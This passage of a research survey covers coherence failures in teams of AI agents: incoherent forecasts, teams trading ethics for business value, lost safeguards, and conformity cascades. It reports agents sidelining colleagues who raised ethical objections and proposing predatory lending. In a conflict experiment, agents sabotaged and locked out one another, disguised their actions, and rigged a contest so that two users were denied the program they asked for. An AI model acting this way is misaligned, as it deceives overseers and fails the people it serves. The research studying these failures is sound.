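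This was one of 100 such questions, all with a positive residual. Some residuals were tiny, such as 0.001 for a question about the setting of a prize-winning novel. The models' estimates could also total too little, as on a question about the World Health Organization's emergency declarations, where they added up to only 0.71. Kotawala found the largest gaps on unfamiliar questions with several possible answers.

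In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all the questions in 469 groups of linked questions, taken from a forecasting benchmark and the prediction market Polymarket. Kotawala made each model's answers to each group coherent, then built a combined forecast for the group by using a randomly chosen model's answer to each question. Doing this four times per group gave 1,876 combined forecasts. Because each model's own answers to a group were coherent, any incoherence in the combined forecasts came from mixing answers from different models.

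| Link between the questions | What coherence requires | Forecasts with a positive residual |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | Estimates add up to 1 | 94% |
| One event is the negation of the other | Estimates add up to 1 | 66% |
| The third event is "p or q" | Its estimate lies within a range | 43% |
| The third event is "p and q" | Its estimate lies within a range | 33% |

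Estimates are more likely to miss an exact total than a range. The figure for negations would be even higher if random picking hadn't given both questions to the same model about a quarter of the time, in which case the answers matched automatically. But the percentages count even trivial residuals. The residual was 0.004 or less in about half of the forecasts that Kotawala later scored as bets.

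The size of the residual depends on how much the models disagree. Suppose one model gives 0.7 and 0.3 to two exclusive outcomes, and another gives 0.5 to each. Half of the random picks take both answers from the same model and leave no residual. The other half have a total of 1.2 or 0.8 and a squared residual of 0.02, so the average squared residual is 0.01. For m exclusive outcomes, the expected squared residual is the sum of the variances of the models' estimates for each outcome, divided by m, provided the repair doesn't push any estimate below zero. Such predictions came within 7% of the measured averages for every link except "and", where the measured average was 17% lower than predicted.

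Using copies of one model therefore reduces the residual but does not eliminate it. With four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 as the specialists, the average residual was still between 22% and 60% of the mixed team's, depending on the link. With three of the models, raising the number of samples per question from 8 to 32 barely changed the residual.

The results above come from assigning questions at random, which a well-designed system would not do. Kotawala also let a model choose a specialist for each outcome and write the specialist's instructions. The average residual over 20 questions fell from 0.231 to 0.113, but all 20 forecasts remained incoherent.

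A rerun with stronger models used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on the 67 groups of exclusive outcomes. The stronger models disagreed less, and the average residual fell 39%, from 0.118 to 0.072. But nothing makes their separate answers add up to exactly 1, and 97.8% of the 268 combined forecasts still had a positive residual, slightly more than before. About a quarter had a residual above 0.1.

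### What the incoherence costs

Kotawala measured how the incoherence affected betting returns by turning 1,770 of the forecasts into bets on events whose results were known. A simple bettor split its money in proportion to the estimates, once using the raw numbers and once using the nearest coherent ones. With the coherent numbers, the bettor's logarithmic growth was 0.115 nats higher per bet, which means about 12% more money each time. The gain averaged 0.221 nats in the quarter of bets with the largest residuals and was zero in the half with the smallest.

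A bettor that splits its money in proportion to the estimates already has shares that add up to 1, so for exclusive outcomes the experiment compares two ways of correcting the total. For the AI startups, dividing each estimate by the total of 2.50 gives shares of 0.16, 0.29, 0.27 and 0.28. Finding the nearest coherent set instead means subtracting the same amount from each estimate, which leaves the first sector close to zero. Part of the gain may therefore come from larger bets on the favourites.

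On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, the proportional bettor gained 0.168 nats from the coherent estimates. Bettors whose own rules correct incoherent estimates gained only 0.006 nats, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the stronger models, even the proportional bettor's gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Incoherence therefore mainly hurts users who don't correct the estimates, and these may include other agents in the same system.

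### Why better prompts do not suffice

When Kotawala let each specialist search the web before answering, the average residual on 30 questions rose from 0.260 to 0.283. The specialists gained information about the world but still didn't know one another's answers. The worst result was for a question about the world's population in mid-2027, split into ranges. Every specialist found recent United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion and gave its own range a probability of about 0.7, so the total reached 2.22.

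Another remedy is to tell the specialists how their estimates are linked. In a test on 100 questions, showing each specialist the full list of outcomes cut the average residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Also telling them that the probabilities must sum to 1 lowered it only to 0.081, a difference that could be chance, so most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives. In a separate test on 20 questions, the specialists saw the list, the rule and one another's first estimates. The average residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but the residual stayed above zero on every question and rose on three.

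The rule does not specify which specialist should defer. If each election agent learns that the other said 0.6 and defers completely, both will answer 0.4. Their total then changes from 1.2 to 0.8, which is still 0.2 away from 1.

Asking one more model to reconcile the answers avoided this deadlock and worked better, cutting the average residual on 100 questions from 0.214 to 0.028. But 15% of the forecasts still had a residual above 0.05, and seven were less coherent than before.

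Planners that could query the specialists without limit did better still. The average residual was below 0.01 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, and zero in all 200 runs with GPT-5.5. So a capable model can make a team coherent, but these planners needed roughly five to seven times as many estimates, which is comparable to having several agents answer every question.

### Repair by projection

Kotawala's own remedy lets the specialists answer as before, then replaces their estimates with the nearest coherent set, an operation called projection. For exclusive outcomes, this means subtracting an equal share of the excess from every estimate. If that would make an estimate negative, it becomes zero and the others absorb the remainder. Links with "and" or "or" impose several limits, so a program corrects for each in turn and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle. This took about a millisecond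 per question and required no extra calls to a model. The comparison with prompting is a little unfair because the program receives the link as an exact formula, while the models had to work from ordinary language.

Projection also reduces the estimates' total squared error, provided the declared links are true. Suppose the real chances in the election are 0.7 for the Republican and 0.3 for the Democrat. The original estimates have a total squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. After projection to 0.5 and 0.5, the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The improvement of 0.02 equals the squared residual, and Kotawala proves that the improvement is always at least that large.

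Projecting the incoherent estimates onto the coherent set moves them closer to the true probabilities because the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The line from the projected point to the original estimates therefore meets the line from the projected point to the true probabilities at a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original estimates to the truth is at least the sum of the squared lengths of these two lines, so it is greater than the squared distance from the projected point to the truth. The election result is also a coherent point, (1, 0) or (0, 1), so projection reduces the squared error measured against the result too, whoever wins.

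The guarantee covers the total, not each estimate. The agent that gave the Republican 0.6 was close to the true 0.7, and projection moved its answer further away. If one specialist is known to be more reliable, adjusting the other's answer more might work better, though Kotawala's guarantee would not cover that method.

Projection can make the estimates less accurate if the declared link between them is false. Suppose both agents estimate 0.3, each for a different party, because an independent candidate is likely to win, but someone has declared that only the two parties can. Projection raises both estimates to 0.5 so that they sum to 1. If the independent wins, the total squared error is 0.50 instead of 0.18.

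In Kotawala's data, projection reduced the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.217 for negations, from 0.219 to 0.211 for "and" and from 0.186 to 0.182 for exclusive outcomes. For "or", the error rose slightly, from 0.256 to 0.258, which Kotawala attributes to a few questions whose recorded results broke the declared link. The gains are small because projection corrects only errors that make the estimates violate the links. If both election agents are badly wrong but their estimates add up to 1, projection leaves the estimates unchanged.

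An operator can also use the residual as an alarm to decide when to ask the specialists again or send the question to a person. A threshold of about 0.15 would have flagged a quarter of the bets, including 91% of those that lost most from incoherence.

### Links that nobody has declared

Both the alarm and the repair need a list of links. When agents exchange structured records, the designers can build the links into the format, for instance by marking a set of fields as probabilities that must add up to 1. When agents write to each other in free text, the links are left implicit. Kotawala leaves open how to recover them, but suggests a classifier that compares pairs of questions as one component. Comparing pairs would miss links like the one among the three data formats, because any two of those findings are compatible.

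An incoherent team looks coherent when the logical link between its agents' conflicting estimates has not been recorded. Suppose one agent gives a probability of 0.8 that a piece of software will ship by June, and another gives 0.5 that its security review will last until August. If nobody has recorded that the software cannot ship before the review ends, the residual is 0. Recording that constraint raises the residual to 0.21.

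## Divided work and conflicting assignments

When a task is divided among agents, the finished parts have to work together, but many of the dependencies between them are never written down. A team can therefore do each part well and still fail at the whole task, which is a case of practical incoherence.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that catches at least 95% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent splits the program into two screening stages, and the hospital will treat only the patients whom both stages flag. The manager gives each stage to a different coder and tells both coders to catch 95% of cases. Each coder builds a stage that catches 97% and reports meeting the target, so the manager delivers the program. If the two stages' misses are independent, the program catches 0.97 × 0.97 of the cases, or about 94%, which is below the hospital's target.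 With eight such stages, it would catch about 78%.

Both reports were true. The problem began when the manager applied the goal for the whole program to each part separately, which is a weaker requirement. The reports then left out the 97% figure, which the manager needed to calculate the combined rate. Running the finished program on some test patients would have revealed the shortfall, but no agent was assigned to do this.

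A single agent could make the same mistake, though it would have both figures and could not leave the final test to another agent. To find out whether dividing the work matters, researchers give the same task to a team and to a single agent running on the same model.

### Teams compared with single agents

In April 2026, Shen and colleagues made this comparison on 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. In ten, a client asks a consultancy for a proposal, in a scenario based on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company. For example, a regional bank wants more profit from its loans, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two, the agents write software: a news recommender that should attract views without spreading misinformation, and a program that should catch sepsis without causing overtreatment.

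In the consultancy teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the software teams, a manager divided the work among coders, who had to approve one another's contributions. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the lone consultant a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them. They also allowed the lone coder more iterations because it had to write the whole program.

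A language model graded each proposal for business value, using a rubric from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution. The software needed no grader, because the researchers could run it and count the views, the misinformation, the costs and the missed cases. They put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics:

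| Task | Business score, team minus single agent | Ethics score, team minus single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis program | +0.16 | −0.15 |

The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps. Shen and colleagues describe a lone agent that refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas, selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and minimising scrutiny from regulators. On this task, single agents scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while teams scored 0.8 and 0.35.

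Refusals explain some of the difference, because a refusal earns full marks for ethics and single agents refused more often. But when Shen and colleagues left refusals out, the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. The model grader might also have rewarded cautious wording, so the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. The crowdworkers, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, while the model grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. The model grader's scores therefore probably overstate the gap, but the human ratings show one too.

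Team structure had little effect on ethics. Across 90 sampled designs with 3 to 16 agents, the main influence was the share of agents that the researchers had told to ignore ethics. The model mattered more than the structure. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, and the newer Opus 4.5 showed a much smaller one on most tasks. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, but they are a poor test of the idea because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

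In a follow-up, Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. They used the team of one manager and eight coders described earlier and made the conflict between the goals explicit. The sepsis program decided whether to treat each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and the average cost per patient was supposed to be at most $1,000. That budget pays for 14 treatments, so a program that stays within it can catch at most half the cases. Catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445.

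On this task, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent, so they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaves on another task.

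A cheap program that misses more cases is not incoherent in itself, and a hospital with very little money might prefer it. The result is troubling because the same model, working alone with the same two goals, balances them differently. The team reached a compromise that any member would probably have rejected if it had been in charge of the whole task.

### Goals that no role covers

The transcripts suggest how this happens. In the consultancy teams of Shen and colleagues, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as web search or financial projections, kept working. Some of these specialists ignored emails from the objectors and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mostly from colleagues who had gone along with the plan.

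In the software teams, safeguards tended to disappear when the manager split up the program. Of 50 single agents that built the news recommender, 30 combined a language model with fixed protections, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams used a language model alone. Colleagues' reviews did not reliably catch such omissions. In one run, a coder that had designed a fairly balanced ranking method agreed when another coder asked it to approve a script that maximised misinformation, even though the two parts of the program worked against each other.

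Such examples show that objections can get lost, but not how often this causes the gap, which Srinivasan and colleagues tried to measure. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. In the sepsis task, responsibility can lapse when a coder tests only its own module and so never sees the complete program send sick patients home. It can also lapse when a coder sees this happen but does nothing, or explains it away, because the fault is in another coder's module.

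An agent often has good reason to keep to its own module. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coding agent that rewrites its colleagues' files without asking can do a lot of damage. But if every agent keeps to its own module, nobody looks after the safety of the whole system unless the manager assigns it to someone.

The researchers had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though a team had nine agents and only one had to do it for the team to be counted. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for testing reduced that gap to 18 points, also adjusting for noticing harm reduced it to 17, and also adjusting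 for attempted fixes reduced it to 4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the reduction comes from the attempted fixes, which makes the analysis less informative than it looks. Attempting to fix the program is so close to the outcome that it is bound to predict the score, and the analysis does not explain why teams made fewer attempts. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

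Changing the team gives better evidence about the cause. When the manager put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, the average sepsis score rose by 26 percentage points. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat or reviews by other agents, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. A reminder about safety therefore cannot explain the whole improvement. It seems to matter that one agent has both the job and the authority to do it.

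In another version, the manager had to write down the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work. This raised the sepsis score by 15 points, but agents didn't test more or notice more harm, so the document probably just made them more cautious. Together, the document and the safety lead raised the score by 32 points, more than the single agents' original lead of 24. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news recommender, though it left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind a single agent. In the consultancy tasks, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's score. All five models were Claudes, so it is unknown whether the same remedies would work for other companies' models.

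### Summaries that lose the cause

Agents in a team often rely on one another's summaries, which can leave out details. Rohit Krishnan's essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, published on Strange Loop Canon, describes how one fact was lost this way. Krishnan simulated a field-service company with tickets, email, chat and billing records, and gave five agents the roles of operations lead, finance controller, customer-success lead, engineering lead and compliance officer. A medical customer then had an outage, and the agents had to find out what had happened and keep the company's records up to date.

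A decision to hold an approval helped cause the outage. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" but did not mention that decision. The engineering agent read finance's note and described the sequence of the release, also without mentioning the hold. The operations agent read engineering's version and changed the work order to "monitoring", with a remark about a handoff. Each entry suited its author's role, but by the sixth round the company's account of the outage no longer included its cause.

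The error also affected the billing system. The company had promised its customer a certain level of service, and a clock timed the outage. The agents left that clock stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. Their written reasons contradicted the official record, so this was a logical inconsistency as well as a practical failure.

Lost information cannot be the whole explanation, because all five agents received the decisive evidence in the fifth round. They then wrote five more reports and corrected nothing. Krishnan suspects that agents stick to the account they have already given and to the job in their prompt. A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds kept the record accurate.

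That control makes the simulation stronger evidence than an anecdote, but it is still weak evidence of how common the problem is. Krishnan does not say how many runs there were, and found this scenario only after several others had failed to produce any drift. For example, the agents stayed honest when the test looked like an invitation to cover something up, and when the serious evidence was in plain view. Several attempts also failed because the agents shared a document that everyone could read, which suggests that a common record may prevent the drift, at least if it exists before the separate accounts become fixed.

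### Teams of medical agents

Choosing the best agent for each part of a task doesn't necessarily produce the best team. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested this on the records of 2,400 real patients with four common abdominal conditions, using separate agents for jobs such as interpreting laboratory results and listing possible diagnoses. A team built from the best performer at each job got 67.7% of the diagnoses right, while another team got 77.4%. An agent can evidently score well at its own stage and still produce output that the next agent uses badly. Teams still generally beat single agents in this study, so the result is not a reason to give all the work to one agent.

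Treatments can also clash when each is reasonable alone. If one agent prescribes a painkiller for a patient's back and another prescribes the same drug for a headache, the patient may take a double dose. The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study* describes a preprint that found such duplicate prescriptions, for painkillers and blood thinners, among 74 critical drug interactions in nearly 4,800 trials. In 30% to 56% of cases, the AI teams recommended something that the individual systems had not. AI evaluators judged 70% to 87% of these additions dangerous, though doctors might have judged them differently.

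In a much smaller study of moral judgments, Hung and colleagues (2026) asked four GPT-4o agents to agree on which casualties to treat first after a disaster. They told one agent to reason as a utilitarian, one to reason as a libertarian, one to follow moral duties and one to seek a reward. Over five rounds of discussion, the agents moved away from their assigned positions and the group became unstable. The reward-seeking agent sounded cooperative but kept giving answers that served its reward.

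Hung and colleagues conclude that individual alignment is not enough for ethical coherence in a group. Their experiment does not really test this, because the four agents never had a common standard of alignment and one of them had a questionable aim from the start. The experiment is better evidence that an agent's cooperative tone can hide its aim. The researchers also ran every session by hand, with a model that is now old, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

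Dividing medical work among agents can have large benefits when the parts are separate. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026), agents looked up information, extracted facts from records and calculated doses, in batches of 5 to 80 tasks. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% on the smallest batches to 16.6% on the largest, whereas the multi-agent system's fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. Unrelated tasks require little coordination, and an overloaded agent may forget things that a team would keep track of. The sepsis program is harder for a team because its parts all affect the same patients.

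### Merged work and shared work

Large software projects have many such dependencies. In August 2026, Anthropic reported what happened when groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the main version of the game, an agent had to submit a pull request, a package of proposed changes that somebody then merges or rejects.

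Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes, which were no use to the game even if the code was good. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. The share of work that was merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic measured how much of the content in the files each agent worked on had been written by others, and the typical share was low for these models. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while also sharing files to a fair extent. A high merge rate can mean either that agents have learned to work together or that they have learned to avoid it. Avoidance is a reasonable way to prevent clashes, and human programmers do it too, but it works only if the project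 can be divided into parts that rarely need to change together.

The games were bad in either case, with baffling interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one the chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' poor taste in games. The experiment also had no single agent for comparison, so the quality of the games is weak evidence about the effects of dividing the work. The merging figures are more informative because they directly measure whether the agents' contributions could be combined.

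### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents building a game shared a goal, but in another experiment Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The agents in each run were copies of a single model, and Anthropic did not tell them about one another. It observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, locked one another out and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed to a settlement. The other runs ended by force, ended when all but one agent gave up, or were never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and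 Mythos Preview were settled within two hours, though not always by truce.

These figures measure how the runs ended, not how well the agents behaved along the way. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid what it had done and negotiated. In several runs that ended in a truce, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The group had become coherent, but through a partly rigged contest that left two of the three users without the program they had asked for. In other successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to settle it, which seems better for the users.

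A fair objection is that the instructions conflicted here, not the agents' judgments. Even wise agents could not have rewritten one program entirely in three languages, so whoever gave the instructions made it impossible for all three agents to succeed.

That is true of the original conflict but not of what followed. Every model faced the same incompatible instructions, yet some reached agreement far more often than others. The difference seems to have depended largely on whether an agent took a colleague's changes for sabotage or worked out that the colleague had different orders. The suspicion of sabotage was false, at least at first, and the instructions didn't require it. Still, the experiment is better evidence of how agents handle a conflict than of how they create one. The objection is more damaging to the study by Hung and colleagues, in which the researchers assigned opposing moral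 views and then asked for a consensus.

The objection does not apply to the sepsis and news experiments, even though their goals also conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the single agent the same two goals as the team, so that conflict cannot explain why the team chose differently. Even if the coders merely followed narrow instructions, the team was responsible for anything those instructions left out, because the manager who wrote them was also an agent, knew both goals and decided what to pass on.

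The objection applies more to the consultancy tasks, because the researchers assigned the narrow roles. An agent assigned only to make financial projections would be expected to do nothing else. But in the main comparison, no role told an agent to disregard ethics or to stop emailing a colleague who objected. Krishnan's company is a clearer case, because all five roles were compatible with keeping an accurate record of the outage, and a single agent kept one.

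## How agents change one another's judgments

Agents that work together often read one another's answers and change their own. This removes many contradictions, because groups tend to agree after discussing a question. But a group may agree on an answer that most of its members would have rejected alone.

One cause of agreement among agents is conformity, the tendency to adopt a judgment because other agents hold it. Agents that run on the same model may also agree simply because they have the same leanings. These two causes are easy to confuse, and an operator who wants to prevent mistaken agreement needs to know which one is causing it.

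### How a majority can trap a group

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues studied groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent saw no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps, including its own last answer.

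Call the two opinions A and B. The group's position, m, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the chance that an agent picks A followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is a standard function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The number h measures their bias toward A. With h = 0.1, an agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when m = −0.1, so B needs a small majority to cancel the bias.

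Suppose that β = 2 and h = 0.1:

| Agents supporting A, out of 50 | Share supporting A | Chance that the next agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 60% |
| 22 | 44% | 48% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 15 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |

A gains supporters on average when the chance is higher than the share, and loses them when it is lower. The tipping point is therefore 20 supporters. If a group starts with 25, support grows to about 49 agents. If it starts with 15, support usually falls to about 2 and stays there for a very long time, even though every agent leans toward A.

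The formula also describes magnets, which can stay magnetised against an outside field. Physicists know when this is possible: β must be above 1, and the bias must be smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with that much bias picks A 74% of the time when the others are evenly split, so a group may fall into the trap even when its agents clearly prefer A.

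Outsiders can reverse a group's majority opinion. Suppose almost all of 50 agents support A, and some agents who always support B join them. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, it takes at least 15 newcomers to turn the majority to B. With 15, the chance that the next agent picks A is always slightly lower than the current share of the original agents who support it. For example, when 40 of the 50 (80%) support A, the chance is 79%. Support for A therefore falls, and it does not recover when the newcomers leave, because by then most of the original agents support B.

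De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats versus dogs. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the trap region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the theory, the researchers took 20 pairs per model and started groups with 95% of agents on the side they were biased against. The calculated limit correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that recovered.

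When Gemma agents started out evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification, but the group almost always stayed with biological sex classification if 90% started there. Temporarily adding 35 stubborn agents also switched the group permanently. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

These experiments are good evidence that conformity can trap a group, but weaker evidence about working teams. The agents had only a list of opinions to go on, and most of the questions had no right answer. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning or set it to a minimum. All five wordings of the prompt produced the S-shaped curve, but changing the wording could move a pair of opinions into or out of the trap region.

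### How group size changes the outcome

Each agent in those groups saw everyone's opinion. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues studied agents that met only in pairs. In their naming game, two agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then meets another partner, with its last five rounds in memory. Nobody asks the agents to agree as a group, but they nearly always end up using the same word.

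The researchers used 11 pairs of words with social associations and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. An agent in this game has only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory. They could then simulate groups of any size without running the models again.

In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen agents' initial preferences, create new ones or reverse them. Agents that already favoured "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that favoured it more strongly. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups usually settled on "African". Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

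The third result is surprising because standard theories of the naming game predict only that groups will exaggerate a bias their members already have. Those theories assume that an agent's bias never changes, but a language model's choice depends on the contents of its memory. An agent might choose two words equally often at first and still give up one more readily than the other after a failed match. Testing the agent alone, with an empty memory, would not reveal this. When tested alone, agents from the four models had almost the same tendencies on "her" and "his", yet groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

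Larger groups were more predictable. The chance that GPT-4o agents settled on "African" was 60% in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories determines the outcome every time. The group size needed for this ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten agents may therefore see only a mild tendency toward an outcome that becomes certain when a company runs thousands.

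The game had no correct word, and the agents had a good reason to conform. The experiment therefore shows that the behavior of single agents poorly predicts what a group will settle on, but it does not show that groups settle on worse answers.

### Influence or shared bias?

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) argues that apparent influence between agents is mostly shared bias. De Nobili placed copies of a model on a square grid and repeatedly asked each one to answer yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers. The question, "What state would you like to have?", was not about any particular subject. De Nobili tested three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 mini and Mistral 7B.

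The analysis splits each choice into two parts:

log-odds of "yes" = 2(b + ck)

Here b is the agent's own bias toward "yes", c is the influence of each neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours that say yes minus the number that say no. At the least random setting, Llama had b ≈ 2.8 and c ≈ 0.35. If all four neighbours say no, then k = −4 and the log-odds of yes are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still says yes 94% of the time. Phi-4 mini hardly responded to its neighbours.

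De Nobili also swapped the labels, so that "yes" meant the state that "no" had meant. Llama and Phi groups then settled on the opposite state, which means they were following the word, not the pattern on the grid. De Nobili concludes that agreement among many such agents is no better evidence than one agent's answer.

For Llama, De Nobili describes the bias as about eight times as strong as the influence. That ratio counts the influence of only one neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have about half the strength of the bias, so the bias still outweighs them.

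The two accounts are easier to reconcile because their formulas have the same form. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, De Nobili's Llama agents have β = 1.4 and h = 2. Since m cannot fall below −1, even a unanimous majority cannot cancel a bias of 2, so these agents cannot be trapped. De Marzo and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B followed majorities only weakly and recovered on the gender question that trapped Gemma. The larger models they tested generally followed majorities more. So De Nobili may be right about small models and meaningless questions but not about agents in general.

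If agents agree because they share a bias, they should give the same answers in isolation, and separate groups should reach the same conclusion. If they agree because they influence one another, separate groups should sometimes reach different conclusions, depending on what the first few agents happen to say.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models this way. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what the others had recommended. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations, and half of these groups also saw the most popular songs listed first.

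Two random halves of the agents that saw no counts produced almost the same chart. With every model, the groups that saw counts produced very different charts from one another. When popular songs appeared first, the recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, in all 13 models. Shared taste cannot explain this, because all the groups for a given model had the same taste.

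But the models differed a lot. Models without built-in reasoning were nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models, and more than twice as unpredictable as people in a similar experiment with real music. When popular songs came first, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. More capable models generally herded less, which seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues' finding about larger models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a capable model can judge a song by its lyrics but has little basis for its own judgment when it sees only a list of opinions.

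Studies of discussion need a similar control, because agents change their answers even when they cannot see anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider exam questions on which they had disagreed. Without seeing one another's answers, the agents changed 37% of their own. Where an agent had kept its answer, it switched to another agent's 29% of the time when it could see what the others had said.

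Even when agents do change one another's answers, the influence may do no harm. Of those 960 switches, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both when the agents had read one another's reasoning and when they had only reconsidered their own.

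Anthropic found cases in which agents made the same choices, probably without influencing one another. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to build something impressive, over half of the agents built either a compiler or a program for rendering light. Agents in this group with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

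### Facts that do not reach the group

Agents may also agree because they have the same evidence. This is a problem when the shared evidence is misleading and the facts that would correct it are scattered among them, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

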